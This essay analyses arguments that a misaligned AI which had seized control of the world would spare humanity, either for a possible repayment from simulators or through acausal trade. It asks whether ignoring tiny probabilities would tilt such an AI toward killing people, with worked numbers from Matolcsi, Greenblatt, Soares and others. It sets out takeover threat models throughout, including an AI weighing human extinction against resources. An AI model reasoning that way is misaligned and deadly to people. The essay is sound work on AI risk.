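# Small certain costs and small uncertain rewards in arguments for sparing humanity

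## The choice an AI would face and the rule of ignoring small chances

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI that had seized control of the world would spare humans even if it cared nothing about them, because someone might pay it to. The payer could be whoever runs the simulation the AI lives in, if it lives in one, or a civilisation too far away ever to exchange messages with it. Sparing humans would cost the AI very little, and a payer with galaxies to spend could offer much more in return. But the payment is far less certain than the cost. Some philosophers hold that a sensible agent should treat very small chances as zero, and an AI that reasoned this way might ignore the payment while still counting the cost.

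The AI in these arguments is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what its makers intended. Sparing humanity means leaving humans alive after the takeover, which would leave the AI with somewhat fewer resources or delay its plans. Repayment means whatever a simulator or a distant trading partner would give the AI for sparing humanity.

The choice arises once an AI is powerful enough that no human can stop it. It can then either spare humans or put the Earth and everything on it to its own uses. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, explains why an AI wholly indifferent to people would use everything. It could use living matter as fuel. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI had no use for the Earth itself. And a species that has just produced one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could produce a rival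 to it. An indifferent AI would have no reason to forgo these gains, but the prospect of being repaid for sparing humans would give it one.

### Who would repay the AI, and why

The idea goes back at least to 2007. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traced it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted that year on SL4, an online discussion list. Nelson developed it in a series of blog posts ending with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). He asked how you could persuade a rogue AI to let you live when you have no power over it, and called this the AI deterrence problem. His answer was to make the AI believe that it might be in a simulation controlled by a powerful friend of yours, who will reward it for treating you well and punish it for treating you badly. Nelson granted that no human would accept such reasoning, but he wanted to know whether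 an AI might.

He also gave a numerical example. Suppose total control of the world is worth 1 to the AI, and ruling the world while leaving people reasonable autonomy is worth 0.999. The AI assigns probability p to being in a simulation whose operators will cut off its reward, leaving it with 0, if it treats people badly. Leaving people reasonable autonomy brings 0.999 either way. Taking total control brings 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, an average of 1 − p. So the AI does better by leaving people reasonable autonomy if p exceeds 0.001. If doing so meant giving up less than a thousandth of its reward, a smaller p would be enough.

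Matolcsi's version relies on a reward and drops most of the threat. Suppose that in some worlds humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, and spreads across much of the universe. People there use a small share of their resources to simulate a great many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over a planet. If computers can't run simulations that convincing, the simulators can use physical planets and watch as life evolves there and builds AI.

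A misaligned AI that takes over inside one of these simulations can earn a reward. It must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave humans unharmed. Then it must rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever or well informed enough to work out whether its world is a simulation, and it forfeits the reward if it starts testing that question before rewriting its code. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes short of torturing sentient beings. Otherwise, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

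An AI that takes over in base reality, a world that nobody is simulating, has the same evidence as the simulated AIs. If the simulators run enough simulations, the simulated AIs outnumber it. By sparing humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. It can go on to conquer the rest of the universe in either case. As it conquers more, it will become more confident that nobody is simulating its world, but by then it will have already bound itself to leave the humans alone.

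Matolcsi admits that ten planets is a made-up number. He would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed on its way to power. He would still give two planets if only some humans survived in freedom, or if the AI kept people only as uploads, which are scanned brains that run as software. If the AI thinks humanity is unlikely to succeed, the simulators can compensate by running more simulations, although he and Soares disagree sharply about how far that can go.

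A civilisation that takes the deal gives away more planets than it saves, and Matolcsi concedes that someone who cares only about total happiness should turn it down. He supports it because he does not want his friends and their children to die in the worlds where things go wrong, and a civilisation that owns galaxies loses very little by giving up a few planets.

The same bargain also works, in principle, without simulators. In acausal trade, two parties who cannot communicate make an exchange, each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. A distant civilisation that cares about humans might predict which AIs would spare them in return for a reward, and devote some of its own matter to whatever those AIs want. An AI that predicts this has a reason to spare the humans in its power. Matolcsi regards his proposal as a form of acausal trade that is easier to think about. Greenblatt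 (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, lists both acausal trade and simulations among the outside motives an AI might have, and treats simulations as a way to strike such a deal with an AI whose decision theory is too naive for acausal trade. An AI that cares only about the effects of its own actions can still worry that it is in a simulation. Greenblatt also mentions aliens whom the AI might eventually meet, and who could reward it directly.

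### What sparing humans would cost

Sparing humanity may mean giving up more than one planet. An AI in a hurry might turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. To keep people alive, the AI would have to build more slowly or start somewhere else. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so each year of delay would put more galaxies permanently out of reach.

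Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, and it contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. A light signal that leaves a year later ends up about one light year short, measured on today's scale. This shortens the radius by one part in 16.5 billion and reduces the volume by three times that fraction, or roughly one part in 5.5 billion. Matolcsi, also drawing on Ord, gives the same loss as three galaxies a year, which is far more than ten planets.

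Matolcsi also considers a worse case, in which alien civilisations are expanding towards us and the AI loses territory to them with each year of delay. Since nobody has conquered the Earth yet, he reasons that the nearest such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, and he puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. This limit is rough, because one light year is one part in 100 million of the distance, but the share of the volume could be up to three times as large. Even so, he thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families to fund payments of around one part in ten million, ten times his estimate of the loss.

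Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, guessed in a comment under Soares's post that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He estimated that an AI could gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of extra resources by killing humans, nearly all of it from avoiding the delay. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison, along with the resources a very powerful AI would need to make sure that humans cause no trouble. His range fits the cosmological figures reasonably well. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion at Ord's rate and about one part in 1.2 billion with Matolcsi's aliens, which is just inside the top of his range.

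Greenblatt separately estimated what the AIs would give up for several kinds of human survival, again as shares of everything they could eventually reach. Keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs' industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would require giving up well under one billionth. The AIs could do this even if they boiled the oceans, by keeping people in a shelter. Preserving the Earth itself would require more, though probably still less than one billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might require about one trillionth, or less.

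Another number that often appears in this debate measures something different. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell of collectors. To leave a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth, the AI would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the light, a little under half a billionth. This is a share of one star's output, so it is not comparable to Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures, although it looks similar. As a share of billions of galaxies, each with billions of stars, the same gap would be smaller by a factor of more than a billion billion. The number also leaves out delay. Yudkowsky used it, with a comparison to a billionaire's fortune, to argue that even a tiny loss counts.

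All the estimates that depend on delay assume an AI, or a group of AIs, that would lose little by waiting. Christiano and Greenblatt both point out that delay matters more in a race between rival AIs, because a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share of the available resources. An impatient AI, one that values a month now more than distant galaxies later, would also give up a lot by sparing humanity.

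### Weighing the cost against the chance

The standard way to weigh a certain loss against a possible gain is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists more often write "expected utility", where utility is value as the agent itself measures it.

Take the cost of sparing as one unit, and write k for the reward-to-cost ratio, the value of the repayment divided by the cost of sparing. In Matolcsi's set-up the AI gains k with probability p, if it is in a simulation whose operators pay, and loses 1 with probability 1 − p. The expected value of sparing is therefore

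pk − (1 − p),

which is above zero whenever p is greater than 1/(k + 1). At ten planets for one, k is 10, and the AI should spare humans if it puts the chance of repayment above one in eleven. If k is a million, a chance of about one in a million will do. Because sparing costs so little, a generous payer can make k very large and still keep almost everything it owns, so on this way of reckoning even a remote chance of repayment might be enough. The formula also makes clear why the cost counts as nearly certain. When p is very small, 1 − p is very nearly 1.

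Some people think remote chances should not have this much influence. A probability threshold, t, is a fixed level below which an agent treats a chance as zero. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls the simplest version of this rule naive discounting. The agent assumes that outcomes with chances below t will not happen, then maximises expected value over the rest.

### Why philosophers proposed a threshold

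The rule is three centuries old. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, arrived at it through the puzzle now known as the St Petersburg game, and made the argument in letters translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In the simplest form of the game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one coin if heads comes on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible outcome adds half a coin to the expected value (1/2 × 1, then 1/4 × 2, then 1/8 × 4, and so on). There are infinitely many such outcomes, so the expected value is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

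In 1714 Bernoulli concluded that very improbable cases must be "neglected and counted for nulls", however large the prize. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, later offered a different explanation, that beyond a certain point more money brings no more pleasure. Bernoulli replied in 1728 that this was not the real reason. He argued that a person who pays 20 coins to play has a very small chance of winning anything, and that an ordinary person regards the win as impossible and the loss as certain. In his view, a small chance of winning a large sum does not make up for a large chance of losing a small one. An AI deciding whether to give up a planet in the hope of repayment could be in much the same position as Bernoulli's gambler.

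The modern version of the puzzle began as a worry about AI. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a stupendous number of people. On the theories of probability he had in mind, a claim becomes less probable as its shortest description grows longer. Yet a few symbols can name a number so large that the threat dominates the calculation even after the deaths are multiplied by their tiny probability. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to do this multiplication would pay. He asked whether people avoid the problem by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, and said that he had no satisfactory answer.

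Pascal's mugging looks much like the argument for sparing humanity. In both, an agent gives up something small because a being outside its world might do something much bigger in response. Matolcsi would reject the comparison because he thinks the AI should consider itself quite likely to be in a simulation. Someone who thinks a simulation is very unlikely will find it harder to tell the two cases apart.

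The best-known recent defence of the threshold is Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues on practical grounds that people who maximise expected utility in situations like the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will, with high probability, end up poor and close to death for no good reason, and that they should therefore discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities involved. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* adds that an agent's information may be too coarse to fix the value of a very small probability.

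### Where the threshold might lie

Bernoulli doubted that anyone could set the level exactly. He wrote to Cramer that there is no reason to count a chance of 1 in 100 as zero but not a chance of 1 in 99. He still tried to infer a level from people's behaviour. Someone who refuses to pay 20 coins to play must regard a prize of 32 or more as impossible, and the chance of winning that much is 1 in 32. If chances of 1 in 32 and below count for nothing, the game is worth 2 coins. Four years later he included the prize of 16 coins, whose chance is exactly 1 in 32, and this single change raised the game's value by a quarter, to 2½ coins.

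Later writers looked for a threshold in the risks that people ignore every day. According to Kosonen, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people do not think about. The mathematician Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances of a man of 47 and a man of 37 dying within 24 hours. He observed that nobody worries about that difference. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is eleven orders of magnitude lower than Buffon's threshold, and he thinks that people may reasonably differ about where to set it.

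Kosonen doubts that any threshold would rule out exactly the choices that seem absurd. With a threshold just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, an agent whose utilities have no upper limit would still give up any finite good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of something sufficiently better.

In all of these proposals, the threshold applies to the chance of an outcome, regardless of its size. By sparing humanity, an AI may give up less than one billionth of what it could reach, but that loss is close to certain, so it stays in the calculation at any threshold anyone has suggested. The reward may be worth a thousand or a million times as much, but it drops out if its chance is below t. An AI that follows the rule then counts only the small loss. Does ignoring small chances therefore give it a reason to kill that it would not have if it counted every chance?

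## The case that ignoring small chances tilts an AI against sparing

For some offers of repayment, ignoring small chances tilts an AI against sparing humanity. Let c be the cost of sparing humanity, R the value of the repayment, and p the chance that the repayment comes. An AI that maximises expected value spares humans whenever pR is greater than c. A threshold user, meaning an AI that ignores chances below a threshold t, spares them only if pR is greater than c and p is at least t. When p is below t, it values the repayment at zero, which is less than c however small c is.

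The threshold gives the AI no new reason to kill. Both AIs want the resources that sparing humanity would use up. The expected-value maximiser also has a stronger reason to spare humanity, which the threshold user ignores.

This argument does not appear in full in any of the sources consulted. It combines two positions that different people have defended. Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends ignoring chances below a threshold. Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, holds that an extremely small motivation could be enough to stop an AI's industrial expansion from killing most people, because keeping them alive requires so little. An AI that follows Monton's advice may lack even that motivation, and so might not spare people even though doing so requires little.

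### A worked example

Suppose an AI ignores any chance below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and sparing humanity takes one billionth of all the resources it could ever reach. That fraction is at the top of Christiano's range and somewhat above Greenblatt's estimate. Suppose also that the repayment is worth one hundredth of those resources and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming. These last two numbers are invented, but they fit a case where the payer has the wealth of a large civilisation and the AI has good reason to doubt that it will be repaid.

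The expected repayment is 1/100,000 × 1/100, or one ten-millionth of all resources. This is a hundred times the cost, so an expected-value maximiser spares humans. An AI that ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 counts the repayment as zero, because its chance is only 1 in 100,000, and refuses to spare them.

The AI treats a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of getting nothing back as a certainty. In the terms of *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, it conditionalises on not being repaid.

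Lowering the cost of sparing humanity doesn't change the threshold user's decision. At Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth for uploads, the expected repayment is 100,000 times the cost, and the threshold user still refuses. It would also refuse if the cost were another trillion times smaller. Increasing the repayment makes no difference either. If the payer offered as much as the AI could ever obtain by itself, the expected repayment would be 10,000 times the original cost of one billionth, and the threshold user would still value it at zero.

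An AI that ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 would change its decision only if the chance of repayment rose to that threshold. At exactly 1 in 10,000, the repayment of one hundredth has an expected value of one millionth, which is a thousand times what sparing costs in the example, and the AI would accept any cost below that value. If the chance were 1 in 10,001, it would accept no cost at all.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes to save humanity by pointing out how cheap it would be. Greenblatt guesses that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive with a probability of about 85%, and that there is about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that small motivations exist and suffice. Besides impatience and races between AIs, his doubts about whether they suffice include irrationality: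 the AI might never get round to such a tiny priority. A threshold user could be patient, unopposed and well organised and still let everyone die, because an improbable repayment gives it no motivation to begin with. (One could call the threshold itself irrational and file this under Greenblatt's last heading, but many philosophers who defend it would object.)

Only part of Greenblatt's 85% is at risk, however. He says an AI might spare humans because it cares about them a little or because someone else might pay it to keep them alive. An AI that cares about humans gets what it wants by sparing them, whether or not anyone repays it. If it values their survival at more than a billionth of all resources, it spares them in the example, whatever its threshold for ignoring small chances. The tilt affects an AI whose only reason to spare humans is the repayment.

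### A better version of the rule gives the same answer

The simple threshold has a technical fault that a defender of sparing might hope to exploit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every single outcome may have a chance below the threshold. If a prize can be any length of life between zero and one year, each exact length has probability zero, and an agent that ignores improbable outcomes has nothing left to consider. Repayments for sparing humanity could easily be like this. Simulators might give the AI one hundredth of all resources, or slightly more or less, and the AI would have to decide whether to count these as one outcome or thousands.

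Beckstead and Thomas describe a repaired version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. A payoff counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The agent compares its options by expected value, leaving out extreme payoffs except to break ties. They think this version is easier to defend than the simple one, although they don't recommend it.

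The AI in the example still refuses. The chance of any repayment is 1 in 100,000, so every possible repayment is extreme, whatever its size. Leaving those out, sparing humanity means losing a billionth of all resources, and refusing means losing nothing. If sparing humanity took no resources, the two options would be tied and even a very improbable repayment would tip the choice in favour of humans, but losing a single atom is enough to prevent the tie.

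An AI could get such a rule from its designers. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes building a cut-off for negligible probabilities into AI agents, so that nobody can exploit them with offers like Pascal's mugging. But if the agent later escaped human control, the same cut-off would lead it to dismiss an improbable offer made on behalf of the people who built it.

### Which offers the two rules disagree about

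The example uses a very generous offer, and it has to. Since k is R divided by c, an expected-value maximiser spares humans when p is above 1/k. A threshold user with the same information refuses whenever p is below t. They therefore disagree when

1/k < p < t.

A chance can satisfy both conditions only if k is greater than 1/t. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 therefore makes a difference only if the repayment is worth more than 10,000 times the cost. In the example, k is ten million, and the two AIs disagree about chances between 1 in ten million and 1 in 10,000. The top of this range is a thousand times the bottom. In general, the top is kt times the bottom, so the range widens as the payer offers more or the cost of sparing falls.

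Throughout this range the expected-value maximiser spares and the threshold user refuses. The opposite can happen only when repayment is almost certain. If the chance of not being repaid is below t, the threshold user ignores it and will spare humans for a repayment barely larger than the cost. With t at 1 in 10,000, this changes the decision only if k is between 1 and about 1.0001, a range too narrow to be reassuring.

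In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes offering an AI ten planets for sparing one. The AI loses its planet only in base reality, so the offer breaks even when the chance of being in a simulation is one in eleven. Below that chance, an AI that ignores small chances and one that doesn't both refuse. Above it, both accept, unless the first AI's threshold for ignoring chances is higher than one in eleven. Even Bernoulli's threshold of 1 in 32 is too low to change the result.

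His other terms give the same result. He would add up to ten planets if the AI also improved life on Earth in ways he and its inhabitants approved of. Ignoring the resources those improvements would take, this raises k to 20 and lowers the break-even chance to 1 in 21. With his suggested rewards for delay, k is 10 again. Nelson's older example has a break-even chance of 1 in 1,000, which is low enough for Bernoulli's threshold to matter but not for Buffon's.

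| Offer | Repayment ÷ cost (k) | Break-even chance | Chances at which a threshold of 1 in 10,000 changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matolcsi's ten planets for one | 10 | 1 in 11 | None |
| Nelson's threatened loss of all reward | About 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| The worked example | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| The same repayment for keeping people as uploads | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000 |

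So the threshold leaves the modest offers unchanged but affects arguments in which a very high k makes up for a very low chance of repayment. Matolcsi has one idea of this kind. Simulators could place the AI in a universe much smaller than their own, so that it suspects the world outside may be vast and hopes to earn a small share of it. That share could be enormous by the AI's standards. An expected-value maximiser might find this tempting even if it thought such simulators very unlikely. A threshold user would ignore the possibility if it put their chance below t, however large their universe might be.

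The choice of threshold matters as much as the offer, which is unfortunate when everyone's survival is at stake. In the worked example, the chance of repayment is 1 in 100,000, so an AI using Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore it and refuse to spare humanity. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 is slightly lower than the chance of repayment, so an AI using it would count the repayment and spare humanity.

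Monton's own threshold, 1 in 2 quadrillion, almost removes the problem. At that level, the two rules can disagree only if the repayment is more than 2 quadrillion times the cost of sparing. If sparing costs a billionth of all resources, the repayment must be worth more than two million times everything the AI could reach. If the repayment can be no larger than everything the AI could reach, sparing must cost less than 1 part in 2 quadrillion, which is a two-thousandth of Greenblatt's figure for uploads. Someone who defends thresholds only to escape the most extreme gambles can therefore accept nearly every offer that an expected-value maximiser would. The tilt is a serious concern only for thresholds closer to Buffon's.

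A payer can also affect the outcome by dividing its budget differently. In a comment under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt describes an offer in which the AI keeps humans alive at a cost of less than one part in 100 million and gets back one part in a million "in expectation". That figure doesn't specify the probability of repayment, which is what a threshold user most needs to know. It could mean a 1 in 10 chance of receiving one part in 100,000, or a 1 in 100,000 chance of receiving one tenth of all resources. An expected-value maximiser has no preference between the two, but a threshold user with Buffon's number takes the first and rejects the second.

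Matolcsi makes a similar point in the same comments, although he doesn't mention thresholds. He would rather run a million simulations and reward the AI with ten planets in each than run one and reward it with ten million. He agrees that an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent, but human behaviour leaves him unconvinced that the AI will be one, so he would prefer it to think that it is probably in a simulation. The same policy makes sense for an AI that ignores small chances, because it secures the higher p that such an AI needs by giving up a large k that it doesn't need.

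### Steep discounts without a cut-off

An AI might discount small chances without treating them as zero. Suppose it squares every chance of repayment before multiplying by the value. In the worked example, 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in ten billion, so a repayment of one hundredth of all resources is worth only a trillionth of them to the AI. Sparing humanity takes a billionth, so this AI also refuses to do it.

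An AI that squares the chance, however, still spares humanity once the cost falls below a trillionth. An expected-value maximiser would accept a cost of up to one ten-millionth, and the threshold user would accept none. Squaring lowers the highest cost the AI would accept by a factor of 100,000, but some positive cost is always low enough. The AI would refuse every positive cost, however small, only if it set the chance to exactly zero.

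Squaring belongs to a family of rules that philosophers take seriously. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Lara Buchak developed, an agent applies a function r to its probabilities to express its attitude to risk. Beckstead and Thomas set out the formula. For an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, it makes the value of sparing

−c + r(p)R.

The AI loses c whatever happens, and it weights the possible repayment by r(p) instead of p. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. In Buchak's formal theory, r must rise whenever p does, from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. So every chance above zero gets some weight, and the AI will spare humans if c is small enough. Beckstead and Thomas make the equivalent point that, unless utility has a ceiling, a large enough reward will compensate for however little weight the agent gives to a chance. They also note that Buchak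 sometimes allows r to stay flat. If r stays at zero until p reaches t, the AI reaches the same verdict as the threshold user in the worked example.

This does not make the squaring AI safer in general. It spares humans only when p is above 1 divided by the square root of k. In the worked example, it needs a chance better than about 1 in 3,200, while the threshold user accepts 1 in 10,000. On a ten-for-one offer with a certain cost, the squaring AI needs a chance of about 1 in 3, while the threshold user accepts anything above 1 in 10. So at the fairly high chances Matolcsi hopes for, general caution about risk could harm humanity more than a threshold would.

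If the sacrifice needed to spare humanity is small enough, the threshold AI requires a higher chance of reward than the squaring AI. With the reward still at one hundredth, both require a chance of 1 in 10,000 when the sacrifice is one ten-billionth. When the sacrifice is one trillionth, the threshold AI still requires 1 in 10,000, but the squaring AI requires only 1 in 100,000 and will accept even lower chances if the sacrifice shrinks further.

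An AI can resist Pascal's mugging without refusing every improbable repayment. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism as the principle that for any finite good, and any chance above zero, there is some greater finite good such that the chance of the greater one is better than having the first for sure. To reject this principle, an agent needs only one case in which no reward would be large enough. It could refuse to stake a whole galaxy on a 1 in 100,000 chance and still stake a billionth of its resources on the same chance. Russell lists rounding small probabilities down to zero as one way to reject fanaticism, alongside putting a ceiling on value or on utility. Rounding down is unusual in ruling out the small stake as well as the large one.

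### The AI that wants a tangible planet

Matolcsi comes closest to this argument in his list of ways the plan could fail. He imagines an AI that laughs at the offer because it would have to give up the "nice, tangible planet" in front of it for a benefit from hypothetical simulators it has never seen.

He tentatively replies that an AI with this attitude would not manage the complicated plot needed to escape its owners and take over the world. But he admits that some people are very shrewd in politics and deception and would never take a simulation argument seriously, and that nobody knows how the AI's mind will work. He concludes that the AI may not spare humans even if doing so is in its interest.

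In the comments, Matolcsi gave the objection more weight. One reader predicted that the AI would ignore anyone raising the simulation argument and turn everyone into paperclips. Matolcsi called this one of the most serious potential objections. He complained that the other commenters assumed the AI would behave optimally, and thought it quite plausible that it would be "just not terribly thoughtful" about simulations and would kill everyone.

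Matolcsi's original guess was that AIs that dismiss simulators will fail. Another commenter argued almost the reverse. An AI that accepts this sort of reasoning about simulators is open to Pascal's mugging in general, so others would learn to exploit it and it would never take over the world. Neither has evidence about real AIs, and both may be thinking of extremes. An AI could listen to offers that have a reasonable chance of being honoured and ignore the rest, which is roughly what a threshold user does.

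Another reply in the thread was that nobody is mugging the AI, because the trade gives it more resources in expectation. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the AI is being cheated. But if the chance of getting those resources is below t, an AI that uses the threshold leaves them out of its calculation, so the reply would not persuade it.

The scoffing AI, which wants a tangible planet, may also think differently from a threshold user. It sounds as though it would refuse even if it were probably in a simulation, because it can't see the simulators. A threshold user can study the simulation argument carefully, estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000, and refuse because of that number. Matolcsi hopes that the scoffing AI would be too foolish to seize power, but this hope is much weaker for a threshold user, since an AI could presumably plan a takeover while ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000.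 However, a threshold user is easier to persuade than the scoffing AI, because it will spare humanity if its estimate rises above t and the repayment is large enough.

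## Whether the chance of repayment falls below the threshold

Ignoring small chances makes no difference to an AI that thinks someone will probably repay it, as Matolcsi believes an AI should. Soares has discussed odds as low as 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Every threshold from Bernoulli's to Monton's lies between these two probabilities.

### Why the chance might be high

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi's main reason for optimism is that the payers can set the odds themselves. Suppose a fraction q of civilisations like ours build AI that shares their aims, and each of them runs N simulations in which an AI takes over. The remaining 1 − q lose control to a real AI. Of all the AIs that take over, the share living in simulations is then

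qN / (qN + 1 − q).

If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds and runs 10,000 simulations, the share is about 91%. If only one in a million succeeds, it needs ten million simulations to reach the same share. At ten planets each, that comes to 100 million planets, or about a thousandth of a single galaxy if each of its 100 billion stars has one planet. This is why Matolcsi thinks the survivors would lack the resources for the scheme only if the chance of success were very low.

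The AI must also believe that the simulators are friendly to humans. Matolcsi expects a young AI to ask who would simulate Earth at this moment, and to think first of Earth's own descendants, which could be humans or the AIs that replaced them. He thinks the humans have at least as much reason to run the simulation. So if the AI is in one, he would put the chance that its simulators are friendly at least as high as the chance that humanity prevailed. The simulators could also have a different recent history from ours, because any civilisation that was once unsure whether it would survive its own AI would have had a reason to make the same plan.

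Another of his ideas applies directly to a threshold user. Simulators could tamper with the AI's reasoning so that it underestimates how often humans succeed. An AI that arrived at a chance of 1 in 100,000 could then not be sure that the number was right. (Matolcsi has doubts about whether it would be ethical to do this.)

Some of Matolcsi's commenters doubted that the reward would come. One said that people today can't bind their distant future selves, and compared the pledge to a child's promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. But another thought an AI would put the chance that people keep the pledge at one half, which is plenty. A third said that a victorious AI could also run simulations, to reassure its earlier self that no humans were watching. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, but rewarding the AIs in them takes many. Some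 humans would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, and an AI that values all planets equally would not match that offer.

Greenblatt is also fairly optimistic, for a different reason. He thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about things like human survival, even if building safe AI is very hard. Most of them may prefer to use their resources for other things, but a tiny fraction of them could be enough. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, he guessed that evolved creatures and their successors control about half of all resources. He thought they could probably still make the repayment even if their true share were one in a thousand.

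Greenblatt gives no separate estimate of the chance of repayment. In his best-known estimate, from 2025, he put the chance that humanity avoids extinction if misaligned AIs take over at about 75%, but this includes cases where the AI spares people because it cares about them. Extinction here means that the takeover kills literally everyone within 300 years, and people who agree to become uploads don't count as dead. He still expects about half of everyone alive to die in a takeover. He also says it's not obvious that an AI would care about acausal trade or simulators at all.

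### Soares's case that few survivors could pay

Soares doubts that anyone who cares about us will be rich enough to pay for our survival. His argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Each branch has a weight, which works much like a probability. Humans who survive in one branch might want to pay for their counterparts in another to be spared.

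Soares thinks a 20% chance of humanity building safe AI doesn't mean that 20% of branches succeed. The 20% may instead reflect our uncertainty about whether the problem is so easy that nearly every branch solves it or so hard that nearly every branch fails. An AI that has taken over knows that its own branch failed, which is strong evidence that the problem is hard and that very few branches contain humans who could reward it for sparing humanity.

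The figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ comes from supposing that 75 quantum coin tosses would all have had to land differently for us to survive. The branches where they did would have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight, and the people in them could get us roughly one star by trading away their entire universe. Soares later explained that he chose the number to mark this limit, not to estimate our chances. He did guess that if Earth is doomed, saving it would now take more than 75 changes, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail. He thought fewer than 75 would very likely be enough if the changes could start 50 years ago, because quantum events affect who is born.

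Greenblatt argues that the odds must be far higher than 2⁻⁷⁵. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. A single quantum coin toss 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born, so one toss can change the risk by about that much, and 75 well-chosen tosses can presumably change it by more. This estimate is a lower bound, and the true figure could be far higher. But Greenblatt admits that if only 1 in 10 billion branches survived, it would be hard for them to buy anything.

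At odds that low, the threshold no longer matters. If sparing humanity takes a billionth of all resources and no one who repays the AI can give it more than it could reach by itself, an expected-value maximiser and an AI with Buffon's threshold disagree only when the chance of repayment is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10,000. In that range, the threshold can lead an AI to kill us when a maximiser would spare us. Both AIs probably refuse if Soares is right, and both spare us if Matolcsi is right.

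An AI that is unsure who is right could easily end up there or higher. Suppose that before the takeover it gave a 50% chance to nearly every branch failing, 49% to nearly every branch succeeding, and 1% to an even split. The takeover all but rules out widespread success, leaving about a 99% chance that survivors are vanishingly rare and a 1% chance that they are as common as failures. The second case alone keeps the chance of repayment above 1 in 10,000, unless survivors would repay less than about 1% of the time. For the chance to fall below Buffon's threshold, the AI has to be very confident in Soares's picture.

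The threshold may also not apply to branches at all. An AI that considers every branch equally real might say that some survivors will certainly repay it, and that the weight of their branch only makes the repayment smaller. The repayment would then be a small but certain gain, which no threshold on chances would remove, though the gain would still have to be larger than the cost.

### Too many to rescue, and rival offers

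Soares argues that the people in other branches who care most about us in particular are those whose history diverged from ours recently, and almost all of them are dead. Those who diverged long ago may be more likely to have survived, but they have no special reason to choose us over countless other doomed populations. If one branch in a billion survives and divides a millionth of its resources among the rest, each doomed population gets one part in 10¹⁵, a million times less than the billionth that sparing us would require.

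Soares used to think distant rescuers had an even bigger problem. They wouldn't know which civilisations had existed and died, so they would make most of their offers to AIs that no real world had ever produced. He compared this to gas that was once squeezed into one corner of a box. It's easy to pick a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but extremely hard to pick one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. He suspected this would leave the rescuers with almost no power to buy anything.

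Soares gave up this argument while he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet about it, and called his earlier reasoning "straightforwardly incorrect". As long as an AI can't tell whether it is real or simulated, it has reason to accept the offer, even if the simulators have never imagined its particular world. The simulators could also find a real example by waiting for a nearby alien species to build a dangerous AI. Soares's retraction strengthens the case for repayment, though he still thinks it would be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence about where it is.

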